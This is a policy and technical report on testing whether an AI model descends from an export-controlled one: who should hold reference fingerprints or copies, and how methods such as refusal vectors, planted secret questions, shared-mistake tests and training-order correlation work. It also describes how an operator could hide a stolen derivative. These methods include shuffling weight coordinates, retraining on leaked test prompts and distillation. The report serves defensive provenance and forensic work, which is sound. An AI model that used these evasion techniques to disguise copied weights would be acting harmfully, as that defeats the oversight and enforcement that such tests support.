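# Reference fingerprints and reference copies of controlled AI models: who should hold them and who should run the tests

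## Why a lineage test needs a reference, and which models are controlled

A lineage test is a statistical test of whether one artificial intelligence (AI) model descends from another. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. They can also make a derivative by training it further, merging it with another model, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old model's outputs, also produces a derivative, but it passes on behaviour without copying any weights.

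Governments have started to restrict, or propose restricting, who may receive or use certain AI models. In this report, a model is controlled if nobody may transfer its weights, or some people may not use it, without government permission or outside the terms of an agreement between states. Sooner or later, a model will turn up under another name in a place where a controlled model is not allowed, and whoever enforces the restriction will have to work out whether it came from the controlled one.

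To test a model's lineage, the tester needs a reference to compare it with. This can be a reference copy, which is a complete, runnable copy of the controlled model, or a reference fingerprint, which is a compact record computed from the model's weights or answers. Somebody has to keep the reference safe, and somebody has to run the comparison. The candidates for both roles are the developer, a national testing institute and an international body. As far as is publicly known, nobody yet keeps a registry of fingerprints for closed, controlled models that records which model each fingerprint belongs to. The evidence on how one might work comes from fingerprinting experiments, catalogues of open models, the arrangements under which outsiders already examine closed models, and much older systems of custody for things like chemicals and virus samples.

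### An invented case

Suppose that company C, in state A, has trained a very capable closed model. Customers can query it through C's service, but the weights stay on C's machines, and A's law forbids C to send them abroad without a licence. A year later, a company in state B opens a service far better than anything it has built before. Officials in A suspect that the service runs C's model, retrained a little to change its manner and hide its origin. The company in B says it trained the model from scratch.

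The officials can begin by asking the suspect model questions. If its answers sound like those of C's model, and it sometimes even gives its name as C's, that is suspicious, but there are explanations that don't involve stolen weights, some of them innocent. Text written by C's model circulates on the web and ends up in other developers' training data. The operator may have distilled C's model through the public service, as American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing. Or the operator may be passing its customers' questions on to C and relaying the replies.

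Even if officials obtained the suspect model's weights, they could not reliably trace its history from the file alone. The operator can rewrite any label in the file, and a familiar internal layout proves little because developers publish their designs and copy one another's. To establish descent, officials would have to compare the suspect model with the model it may have come from, which they do not have.

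With a reference in hand they can measure something. Write *s*(*M*, *R*) for the similarity between the suspect model *M* and the reference *R*, on whatever scale the test uses. The score means nothing by itself, because models with no common ancestor also resemble each other to some degree, having learned from much the same text. So the tester computes the same score for a set of comparison models, which are models known to be unrelated to C's. If there are *n* of these, and *k* of them score at least as high as the suspect, then

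*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

is the chance of so high a ranking if the suspect were just one more unrelated model. With 99 comparison models and none scoring as high, *p* is 0.01. To reach one in a thousand the tester needs 999 of them. (This is not the probability that the operator is innocent, which also depends on everything else the officials know.) The calculation assumes that an innocent suspect would look like a random draw from the comparison set. If the comparison models are older, or smaller, or trained mainly in another language, that assumption fails and the figure misleads.

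Anyone can get *R* for free when the model is open, meaning its developer has published the weights. They can download the model, compute a fingerprint and repeat the test, and so can the operator in B who wants to contest the result. Researchers have already built catalogues of open models this way. Outsiders cannot make the reference for a closed model themselves. At best they have black-box access, meaning they can collect answers from C's public service. They cannot run any test that needs white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internals, and their black-box access lasts only as long as C keeps the service running unchanged.

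B's other problem, probably the more serious one, is that it cannot tell which model C's fingerprint came from. Even if a fingerprint made from answers closely matches the suspect, C could have computed it from the suspect instead of its own model, by collecting the suspect's answers like any other customer. A reference that C deposited with someone else before the suspect service existed is therefore much stronger evidence than one that first appears after the accusation, which is weak however good the statistics are.

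### Five roles

Arguments about who should "hold the reference" tend to run several jobs together. There are five.

| Role | Task | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Asks for the test and states the suspicion | State A's export office |
| Depositor | Supplies the reference copy or fingerprint | Company C |
| Custodian | Keeps it | C, an institute in A, or an international body |
| Tester | Runs the lineage test | Any of the same candidates |
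| Decision-maker | Decides what follows from the result | A court in A, or the states together under an agreement |

No statute assigns these roles for AI models, so the case for combining any of them has to rest on incentives. Custodian and tester are the most natural roles to combine, because a copy that never leaves its building can't be intercepted on the way to a laboratory, though outsiders then need another way to repeat the test. Depositor and custodian can also be the same party, and for a closed model they are by default, since C already guards its own weights. That arrangement is more credible if C lodges a cryptographic hash of the reference elsewhere at the start. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so C could not swap the reference later without detection. The hash would not show that C had put the right model in the file to begin with.

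Within one country, the requester and the decision-maker are often the same body. For example, an export office investigates a breach and also imposes the penalty, subject to court review. B has no particular reason to accept that arrangement.

Whoever requests a lineage test should not also run it if anyone means to act on the result. The tester chooses the similarity measure, the comparison models and the threshold for calling a match, and a tester who wants a match can make those choices after seeing the scores. If A's officials only want to know whether a suspicion is worth pursuing, they can run the test themselves.

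The tester should not be the decision-maker either, because a match establishes that one model descends from another, but not whether the transfer was illegal. C may have had a licence, or may have sent the weights to B before the restriction began, and a lineage test does not show when the weights were copied.

### What the United States has controlled

The United States first put model weights under export control in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added Export Control Classification Number 4E091 to the export list. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule's scope in a client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The new entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers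 the controls, would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. A licence exception allowed exports of weights to end users in eighteen friendly countries and territories besides the United States. The rule also covered the weights of certain closed models produced abroad. It excluded open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

The eighteen countries included Britain and Japan, so on the face of it a testing institute in either could have received a reference copy without a licence. Austria and Switzerland were not included, so an international body in Vienna or Geneva would have faced a presumption of denial. The exemption for weaker closed models also meant that the set of controlled models would change whenever someone released a better open one. A registry built around 4E091 would therefore have had to track models leaving control as well as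 entering it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that its officers were not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026. That notice states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions the notice removed. The notice's new controls apply to advanced chips and to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

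In the meantime the Commerce Department had controlled two models by a different route. On 12 June 2026 it sent the American developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and says it covered release to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

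The requirement lasted eighteen days. Cyber Security News (2026) traces it to concerns raised by Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers that users might bypass the models' safeguards. It also quotes the 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement.

The episode matters for custody in two ways. First, an outside tester who relied on Anthropic's public service for reference answers would have had none for those eighteen days, unless they had saved some beforehand. Second, the control applied to people as well as places. The withdrawal letter mentions "deemed" exports, the American term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. Under such a control, a custodian anywhere, even in the developer's own capital, would need a licence before foreign staff could access the reference copy, and most of an international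 body's staff would be foreign.

The law is unsettled on whether merely questioning a model counts as receiving an export, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out at the time. BIS had long held that it does not. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau saw no export when foreigners used software hosted on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In the invented case, experts from B could question C's model and compare its replies with the suspect's without a licence if A takes this older view, but they would need one if A follows the June letter.

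### Whether any model is controlled today

As of early December 2026, no model is publicly known to be controlled in the United States. The only classification written for weights is no longer in effect, and neither is the one known licence requirement for named models. There could still be a letter that hasn't been made public, since the June letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later.

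China is closer to having a standing control. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, some of them concerning large models, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), by the business news site Caixin (财新网), the restriction would apply to models with more than two trillion parameters (in effect, individual weights). Models already released openly would be exempt, and future open releases would get an automatic licence.

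The Chinese limit is based on a model's size, while 4E091 was based on the number of operations used to train it, so the two would cover different models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A two-trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token therefore passes 10^26 operations after roughly 8 trillion tokens. If it uses only a tenth of them on each token, as many large models do, it needs about 83 trillion. Outsiders usually don't know a closed model's size or how many operations its training took, so under either rule the custodian would depend on developers to declare which models qualify.

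The draft also defines "export" in a way that suits lineage testing fairly well. In a question-and-answer page issued the same day, 商务部 (2026) explained that installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export. Offering it to foreigners through a programming interface, an app or a web service would not, nor would lightweight versions running on users' own devices. If A had such a law, it would have no case against the operator in B for merely relaying questions to C, but it would have one if the service ran on an unlicensed copy of the weights. A lineage test alone cannot distinguish these two cases, because in both the answers come from C's model or something made from it. A would also need evidence of where the computation takes place. Because small on-device versions are exempt, a suspect model could also descend from weights that left A lawfully.

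For now, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they export. This requirement took effect with the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Registering is not the same as getting permission, so it does not make a model controlled in the sense used here. On the form, exporters mainly give the two parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. Nobody could later use this information to recognise a model. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Unless the ministries have since adopted the draft, China has no controlled model under this catalogue either.

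The custody question therefore mostly concerns the future. There are good reasons to wait for a lasting control before making full reference copies, which are dangerous to keep. The case for waiting is weaker for fingerprints. The June letter arrived without warning, and B's objection would apply to any fingerprint that a developer first produces after a dispute has begun.

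## Deciding what to hold: a full copy, a fingerprint or secret test questions

What company C should deposit depends on which test will be run later and how much of the suspect model the tester can access. The tester might get the model's weights through an inspection or a court order, but more often will have access only to the public service. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, which researchers call grey-box access.

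A reference copy supports almost any test but is awkward to keep. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. Running it requires several servers, its software and its prompt format. Most fingerprints take up less space than a photograph. But each works with only one kind of test, so the custodian has to know what that test can do before deciding to hold only a fingerprint.

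### Comparing weights

With the weights of both models in hand, a tester could simply subtract one set from the other. Retraining usually moves each weight only a little, so a careless copy would stand out at once. A careful operator can disguise it for almost nothing, because many different sets of weights produce the same answers. In the attention layers of a language model, for instance, there are pairs of matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ that affect the output only through their product. If the operator replaces them with *W*₁*R* and *R*⁻¹*W*₂, where *R* is any invertible matrix, the individual numbers change, but

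(*W*₁*R*)(*R*⁻¹*W*₂) = *W*₁*W*₂

and the model behaves exactly as before.

GhostSpec, a method by Wang, Ma and colleagues, uses matrix products that survive this kind of disguise. It applies singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix by how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and keeps the result as a compact fingerprint. The custodian holds this fingerprint, and the tester computes one in the same way from the suspect's weights. Catalogues of open models can also use such fingerprints. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) pairs weight-derived signals with behavioural fingerprints from another firm, VAIL.

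A white-box fingerprint can be as small as one vector. Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, identified models by the internal trace this training leaves. They gave each model about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, at every layer for the last token of each prompt. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one at each layer, then averaged these differences over the middle layers to get one "refusal vector" per model. To compare two models, they took the cosine of the angle between the models' vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

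Across seven base models, compressed versions had similarity scores of at least 0.97 with their parent, fine-tuned versions 0.68 to 0.93, and merged models 0.67 to 0.79. Independently trained models scored below 0.1. Xu and Sheng matched 76 derivatives from six families to their nearest base model and found the right family every time. Variants retrained to stop refusing still scored about 0.5. Pruning, which deletes many of the weights, lowered the score further, and a pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against its siblings. The custodian would hold one vector, or a 512-bit hash of it that roughly preserves similarity.

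Xu and Sheng did not test attacks on the vector itself, and one such attack is easy. The order in which a model stores its internal coordinates is arbitrary, so an operator can shuffle them consistently through the whole network without changing the model's answers. The shuffle also reorders the refusal vector, so its cosine with the stored vector falls to about zero. A tester who holds C's full weights can look for the shuffle by matching the two models part by part, and then undo it, but a tester who holds only the vector has much less information to work with.

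Some white-box tests require the custodian to hold more than a vector. In one comparison, two older methods, HuRef and REEF, correctly identified the parents of all 48 derivatives, as did the refusal vector. HuRef works from the weights. REEF compares two models' internal states on the same inputs, so the custodian would need a runnable copy, or at least a saved file of the reference's states on a fixed set of inputs.

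### Counting agreements

If the tester can only query the suspect, the plainest method is to count how often it gives the same answer as the reference. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester draws *T* short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation ("To be or not to" is useless, because nearly every model continues with "be"). Each model receives every prompt, and the tester records only the first token of its reply. If *f* is the reference and *g* the suspect, their agreement rate is

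μ = (1/*T*) × (number of prompts *x* on which *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*))

Like any similarity score, this rate needs a baseline, so the tester also measures the suspect's agreement with each of *m* comparison models, giving μ₁ to μₘ, and checks whether μ is higher than every one of them by more than luck would explain. For comparison model *i*, the test statistic is

*z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*q*(1 − *q*)/*T*)

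where *q* is the average of μ and μᵢ. Each *z* converts to a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal. Running many comparisons gives luck more chances, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold with the Holm–Bonferroni method: the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to the largest, which must be below 0.05. The test reports descent only if all of them pass.

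Suppose *T* is 1,000, and the suspect agrees with C's reference on 620 prompts and with the closest comparison model on 540. Then *q* is 0.58, the denominator is about 0.022, and *z* is about 3.6. The p-value is roughly 0.00015, which is a clear match. Now suppose the operator's expert finds another unrelated model, which agrees with the suspect on 615 prompts. Then *z* is only 0.2 and the p-value is about 0.4, so the test no longer shows a match, although neither the suspect nor the reference has changed. With the reference at 620, the test shows a match only if no unrelated model agrees with the suspect on more than about 583 prompts.

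The *z* of 3.6 accounts for luck in the draw of prompts but not in the choice of comparison models. The ranking formula given earlier, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), accounts for the choice of models, and with ten of them it can never go below 1/11, or 0.09. A tester should report both figures. Using more prompts doesn't solve the problem either. With 100,000 prompts and the same rates, 62.0% against 61.5%, *z* rises to 2.3 and the test finds a match again, though shared training data could easily explain such a small gap.

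Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect when they tried the test on more than 600 open models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test reached 90 to 95% precision (the share of reported matches that were real) and 80 to 90% recall (the share of real derivatives it caught). On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. In these runs the tester had to pick the parent from a list. When the tester named one suspected parent beforehand, as the officials in A would, precision came close to 100% and recall stayed about the same.

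The choice of comparison models mattered more than the number of prompts. With only four comparison models, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. This is a serious problem for controlled models. The right comparison models for C's model are its nearest rivals. The tester would need their answers to the same prompts, but most of them are probably closed models belonging to C's competitors.

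To run this test, the custodian only has to hold the prompts and the reference's first tokens, which take up a few hundred kilobytes at most. But the prompts are fixed, so an operator who got hold of them could train the suspect model to answer them differently. Nikolić and colleagues assumed an operator who does not adapt to the test. If the custodian has a runnable copy, the tester can draw new prompts on the day of the test, so the operator can't train the suspect model on them in advance.

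Fixed answers can also fail without an adversary. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reran the agreement test on 56 open models, querying each in the way its publisher recommends. Some references therefore received bare text while many suspects received the same text wrapped in a chat format. The test scored an AUC of 0.556, where AUC is the chance that a real derivative scores higher than an unrelated model, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When both received bare text, it scored 0.988. A custodian could store answers in several formats, but C cannot know in advance how the operator of a future service will format its customers' questions.

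### Questions chosen to expose one model

Most random prompts reveal little about any particular model. A developer can use the model's logits (the raw scores it assigns to every possible next token) to search for prompts that reveal more.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, append a string of tokens to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". They choose a pair of words and adjust the string until the source model is slightly more likely to output the first word than the second, and much less likely to output any other. There is no reason to expect an unrelated model to have the same slight preference. About 300 such prompts make up a fingerprint, and the tester counts how many of the preferences the suspect model shares. The threshold for a match is the average score of unrelated models plus a set number of standard deviations.

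In black-box tests on about 700 derivatives of five open models, the method, called LLMPrint, caught 81% to 98% of derivatives, depending on the base model and the kind of change, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Building the fingerprint for an eight-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. Afterwards, the custodian needs only the prompts, the word pairs and the source model's preferences. However, the black-box test takes 30,000 queries (100 for each prompt), which an operator might well notice.

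The prompts and word pairs must stay secret. Hu and colleagues found that retraining could defeat the fingerprint completely when a simulated operator had them, but nearly all the derivatives remained detectable when the operator knew only how the method worked. If the prompts leak, somebody has to run the search again on the source model, which requires its weights.

Stemma, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, uses questions on which the source model is firmly wrong. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars infer descent from variants that one copy inherits from another. Zhang and colleagues start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and ask the source model each one four times, rotating the answer options. They keep a question if the model sticks to the same wrong answer by a wide margin and an unrelated model rarely chooses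 it. The best 40 questions and their wrong answers form the fingerprint. To check a suspect model, the tester asks all 40 questions in four rotations, for a total of 160 queries.

In one example, the source was the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A fine-tuned derivative gave the same answer as the source on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10. With random questions, the derivative matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. Over 770 pairs of models, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 and caught 88% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. LLMPrint reached an AUC of only 0.516 on the same pairs, far below the results reported in its own paper. Differences in prompt format probably explain part of that drop.

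Stemma's figures may not carry over to controlled models, for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues did not test an operator who adapts, and their questions come from a public set, so an operator could retrain a model on the whole set. Second, the models they tested had at most 14 billion parameters and made many mistakes. A leading model gets most MMLU questions right, and many of its remaining answers marked wrong may reflect errors in the answer key, in which case other strong models would give the same answers. C would need a harder and preferably private set of questions.

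### Planting the questions in advance

A developer can also train a model to give particular answers to secret questions. This changes the model slightly, and it only helps if the developer does it before the weights leak.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, train a model to reliably give predetermined answers to ten questions. To select each answer, they run the question, the full set of ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers through a cryptographic hash function. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, determines which answer on the list is used. Because developers can't choose the answers freely, it is much harder for them to pass off somebody else's model as their own by collecting its ordinary replies.

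Two correct answers out of ten count as a match. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives any one of the planted answers with probability 0.001, so the chance of a false match is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045

The tester asks only ten questions, compared with 160 queries for Stemma and 30,000 for LLMPrint. The fingerprint mostly survived fine-tuning in the experiments, although in the worst case the tester needed 270 attempts. When another model paraphrased every output, two of the ten answers still survived, which was just enough for the test to work.

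Other researchers had less success with Chain & Hash. Xu and Sheng measured an average success rate of 58% on the 48 derivatives that the white-box methods all identified. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, fine-tuned a marked model on four datasets and could still detect the mark after two of them.

To prove a match to anyone else, the claimant also has to reveal the secret questions, and every operator can then block them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* for planting far more keys, both for this reason and because users who pool their copies could otherwise work out which keys to avoid. A custodian who holds thousands of keys can reveal a few in each dispute. With ten, C has enough for perhaps two or three disputes.

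### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use a record that every developer could keep anyway, the order of its training examples. A palimpsest is a parchment scraped and written over that still shows traces of the older text. Similarly, language models retain more from recent training examples than from early ones. If the suspect descends from C's model, it should therefore predict C's later training examples slightly better than the earlier ones.

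The tester takes *n* of C's training examples, obtains the probability that the suspect assigns to each, and computes the rank correlation ρ between those probabilities and the order in which C's model saw the examples. If C shuffled its data at random, a model with no connection to C's can correlate with that order only by chance, however similar its own training data was. The p-value is therefore exact and needs no comparison models, which removes the weakest part of the agreement test. With 100,000 examples, even a ρ of about 0.018 gives a p-value of one in a hundred million.

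Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower in all but six cases.

The custodian has to hold a random sample of the training examples with their positions. The order does not need to be secret, but C must commit to it beforehand. Otherwise C could query the suspect, sort its own examples by the probability the suspect assigns to them, and present the result as the training order. Depositing a hash of the ordered list would prevent this. Developers may still object to handing over the examples because they can be commercially sensitive or legally awkward. The tester also needs probabilities from the suspect, or enough queries to estimate them, and many services don't provide either.

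Kuditipudi and colleagues also have a method that needs only a few hundred tokens of the suspect's text and no queries. The tester repeats the last part of C's training run several times on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original model better than it fits the reruns. Besides a reference copy, the tester needs an intermediate version of the model, the training data for the final stretch, and the computers to train on. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^24 operations each time, so this method is hardly practical for the largest models.

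C may be able to fix a reference even earlier. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a fingerprint on the persistent biases left in a model by the random numbers it starts training with. If the method works on the largest models, C could deposit such a reference before the model had any capabilities.

### What still works after distillation

Because distillation copies no weights, weight comparison will normally find nothing. The evidence on refusal vectors is less clear. Xu and Sheng include one "distilled" model among their Llama derivatives, and it scored 0.53 to 0.63 against most of the others. That model, released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, began as Llama weights and then learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The result shows that Llama's vector partly survived this training, but not that a student acquires its teacher's vector. If the student's internal states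 have a different length from the teacher's, the tester can't compute the cosine between their vectors.

Planted questions fail to identify a distilled model because whoever distils the original never asks them, so the student never learns the answers. Sun and colleagues trained students on 1,000 outputs from marked three-billion-parameter models and could not detect Chain & Hash or any of four other planted fingerprints in any student.

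Their own method, PROSE, did better because it marks ordinary answers. They train the model to state its conclusions in one subject, such as school mathematics, using particular sentence structures, each defined by the relations between its concepts rather than by exact wording. To check a suspect model, the tester asks 100 ordinary questions in that subject and counts the answers that contain one of the structures. More than 22 is a match, with a false-alarm rate of at most one in a thousand. When only 50 of the student's 1,000 training examples were mathematical, 57 of its 100 answers carried the mark. With no mathematical examples, the mark did not transfer. The custodian holds the secret structures, test questions and detector settings. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also developed a fingerprint specifically for distillation in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026).

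If C planted nothing, the tester has to rely on style. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that students imitated their teacher's grammatical patterns, such as the typical order of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but that shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher. The custodian could hold a large sample of C's outputs to compare these patterns.

Officials in A will sometimes want a reference that does not survive distillation. If A's law restricts the transfer of weights and the operator only trained on answers from C's public service, a PROSE match would be correct, but the operator might still have broken no export rule. Weight comparison suits that law better because it usually misses distilled models. A custodian who holds both kinds of reference can distinguish the cases, because a match on behaviour with a clear mismatch on weights points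 towards distillation.

### When the reference has to answer live

Every fingerprint based on answers records how C's model behaved under certain conditions, and it can mislead badly when those conditions change. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied resellers who forward the first few turns of a conversation to an expensive model and then secretly switch to a cheaper one. The cheaper model imitates the style of the conversation so far, so a text classifier caught fewer of the substitutes. The share it caught fell from 97% to 72% when a DeepSeek model replaced Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when the smaller Claude Haiku did.

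Recorded references also produced false alarms. Tian compared answers collected in fresh conversations with the same model's answers late in a long one. With questions such as "pick a random number", the comparison wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the open model Gemma-3-27B in all of them. Long conversations also weaken other behavioural tests. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the AUC fell from 0.87 in the first six turns to 0.77 later.

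Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the real model the same conversation history that the suspect received. The tester collects four answers from the real model at each of four turns and checks whether the suspect's answer stands out among them. On two closed models, this caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. Each audit took 16 calls to the real model and cost up to 45 cents. Timing also mattered. In an earlier run, where the reference answers came two to four days after the suspect's, LINEUP wrongly flagged three of 24 honest sessions.

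LINEUP tests which model is being served, so it cannot show whether one model was derived from another. A retrained derivative of C's model would probably stand out among the real model's answers, even though it is still a derivative. In the invented case, LINEUP would help to check whether the operator in B is simply relaying questions to C. Lineage tests face the same problem that LINEUP solves, because the operator's service may put its own hidden instructions before every question. To adjust for this, a tester can try similar instructions on a running reference copy, but not on a list of stored answers.

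### Choosing between them

The main argument for holding only fingerprints is that they expose much less. Anyone who steals a reference copy has the model itself. A stolen refusal vector is of little use to anyone without the weights, and anyone with the weights can already compute it. Stolen test questions do more harm because they help an operator hide a derivative, but they don't let anyone run C's model.

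The argument against holding a fingerprint is that it ties the custodian to one method, and researchers have soon found weaknesses in these methods. The agreement test dates from early 2025 and LLMPrint from later that year. By July 2026, Zhang and colleagues had found conditions in which both did little better than chance. Chain & Hash appeared at a leading conference in 2026, and before the end of the year Sun and colleagues had shown that distillation removes it. A dispute may come years after the deposit, and if the method has failed by then, making a new fingerprint will require going back to the model.

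Holding several kinds of fingerprint helps and costs little, but it doesn't cover fingerprinting methods invented later or let the tester draw fresh questions. Both require a runnable copy, though C can keep it. If C deposits a hash of the weight file along with the fingerprints, an observer can later check C's copy against the hash and watch C compute a new fingerprint from it. This works only if C keeps the old weights and cooperates, which a company that is bankrupt or has something to hide may not do.

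For most controlled models, it is sensible to deposit a hash of the weights, a weight-derived fingerprint, a private set of questions with the reference's answers, and a hash of the training order, and to require C to keep the model runnable. C must plant any secret questions before the weights can leak, and must commit to the training order before anyone has a suspect in mind. A second full copy held outside C is worth its risks only where the tester needs live answers or fresh questions and cannot rely on C to provide them.

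| Test | What the custodian holds | Access to the suspect | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison (GhostSpec, HuRef) | Compact record computed from the weights | Weights | Normally finds nothing |
| Refusal vector | One vector or a 512-bit hash | Weights | Unproven |
| Next-token agreement | Prompts and first tokens, or a copy for fresh prompts | Answers | Unproven |
| Optimised prompts (LLMPrint) | About 300 secret prompts, word pairs and preferences | Answers; probabilities help | Unproven |
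| Shared mistakes (Stemma) | 40 questions and wrong answers | Answers | Unclear; results pool distilled models with other derivatives |
| Planted questions (Chain & Hash) | Secret questions, answer list and hash function | Answers | Fails |
| Planted sentence structures (PROSE) | Secret structures, test questions and detector settings | Answers | Works if the student saw some of the marked subject |
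| Training order | Sample of training examples with their positions | Probabilities, or many answers | Unproven |
| Same-history comparison (LINEUP) | A running reference | Answers | Does not test descent |

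## Building and searching a registry of fingerprints

In the invented case, the officials in A already suspect a particular parent model. Often, officials will have only a surprisingly good new service and will want to know whether it descends from any controlled model. To find out, they need a registry of fingerprints and a way to search it without accusing anyone because of a chance match.

### What each entry has to record

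A model's answers depend on how it is run, so a registry entry has to record much more than the model's name. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) lists what can change a hosted model's answers: the weights, the software that runs them, shortcuts that make them cheaper to run, and settings such as hidden instructions. If the entry leaves these out, nobody can tell later whether a mismatch came from a different model or a different setup.

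A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted a model's answers slightly more, on average, than replacing it with another model from the same family. Outsiders usually can't see what temperature a service uses, so DistDNA stores several fingerprints of each model, taken at different settings, and compares the suspect with the nearest. In a test with 30 models, storing eight fingerprints per model instead of one raised the share of correct identifications from 82% to 99%.

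Image generators have the same problem. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, developed LineagePrint, which averages features from a batch of images or speech recordings into a fingerprint of the generator. In one experiment they changed only the decoder, the part that turns the model's internal result into pixels. LineagePrint then attributed all 24 batches from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Image size also mattered. Registering two base models at additional, smaller sizes corrected the family attribution for 182 of 192 batches from their relatives. Chen and colleagues advise a registry to hold one fingerprint for each combination of base model and resolution, and to record which decoder the model ships with.

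Numerical precision is a similar case for language models. The registry software from VAIL, a model-fingerprinting firm, treats copies of the same weights on different machines, or in different file formats, as one model. Their fingerprints should have a similarity score of at least 0.998 out of 1. The software gives separate entries to versions that store the weights at different precisions.

An entry for company C's model would therefore need at least the following.

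| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Name, hash of the weight file, precision of the weights |
| Method and version | Fingerprinting program, its version number and a copy of its code |
| Settings | Prompts, chat format, temperature, hidden instructions, serving software |
| Dates | When C computed the fingerprint, and when the custodian received it |
| Who computed it | The person who ran the program, and any outside witness |
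| Known relatives | Parent models, compressed and on-device versions, open releases |
| Evidence | For each relative, the document or check that establishes the relationship |

The date of receipt answers B's objection that C made the fingerprint after seeing the suspect. The version number matters because scores from different versions of a program may not be comparable. When the program changes, somebody has to recompute every entry. Only C can do that for C's model, so the entries for controlled models are the most likely to go out of date.

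### Documented descent and measured similarity

The entries for relatives need the most care, because people easily confuse a model that came from another with one that only looks like it. Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution* separates the two by defining models as related only if a causal chain connects their weights. Each link in the chain can be further training from the parent's weights, distillation, a mechanical change such as compression or merging, or plain copying.

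Sharing a design, training data or a family name does not make two models related under the Constitution. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, two sizes of the same Meta model, are unrelated. Two models trained separately from the same random starting numbers are also unrelated, so a SeedPrints match, which relies on those numbers, would not establish a relationship by itself.

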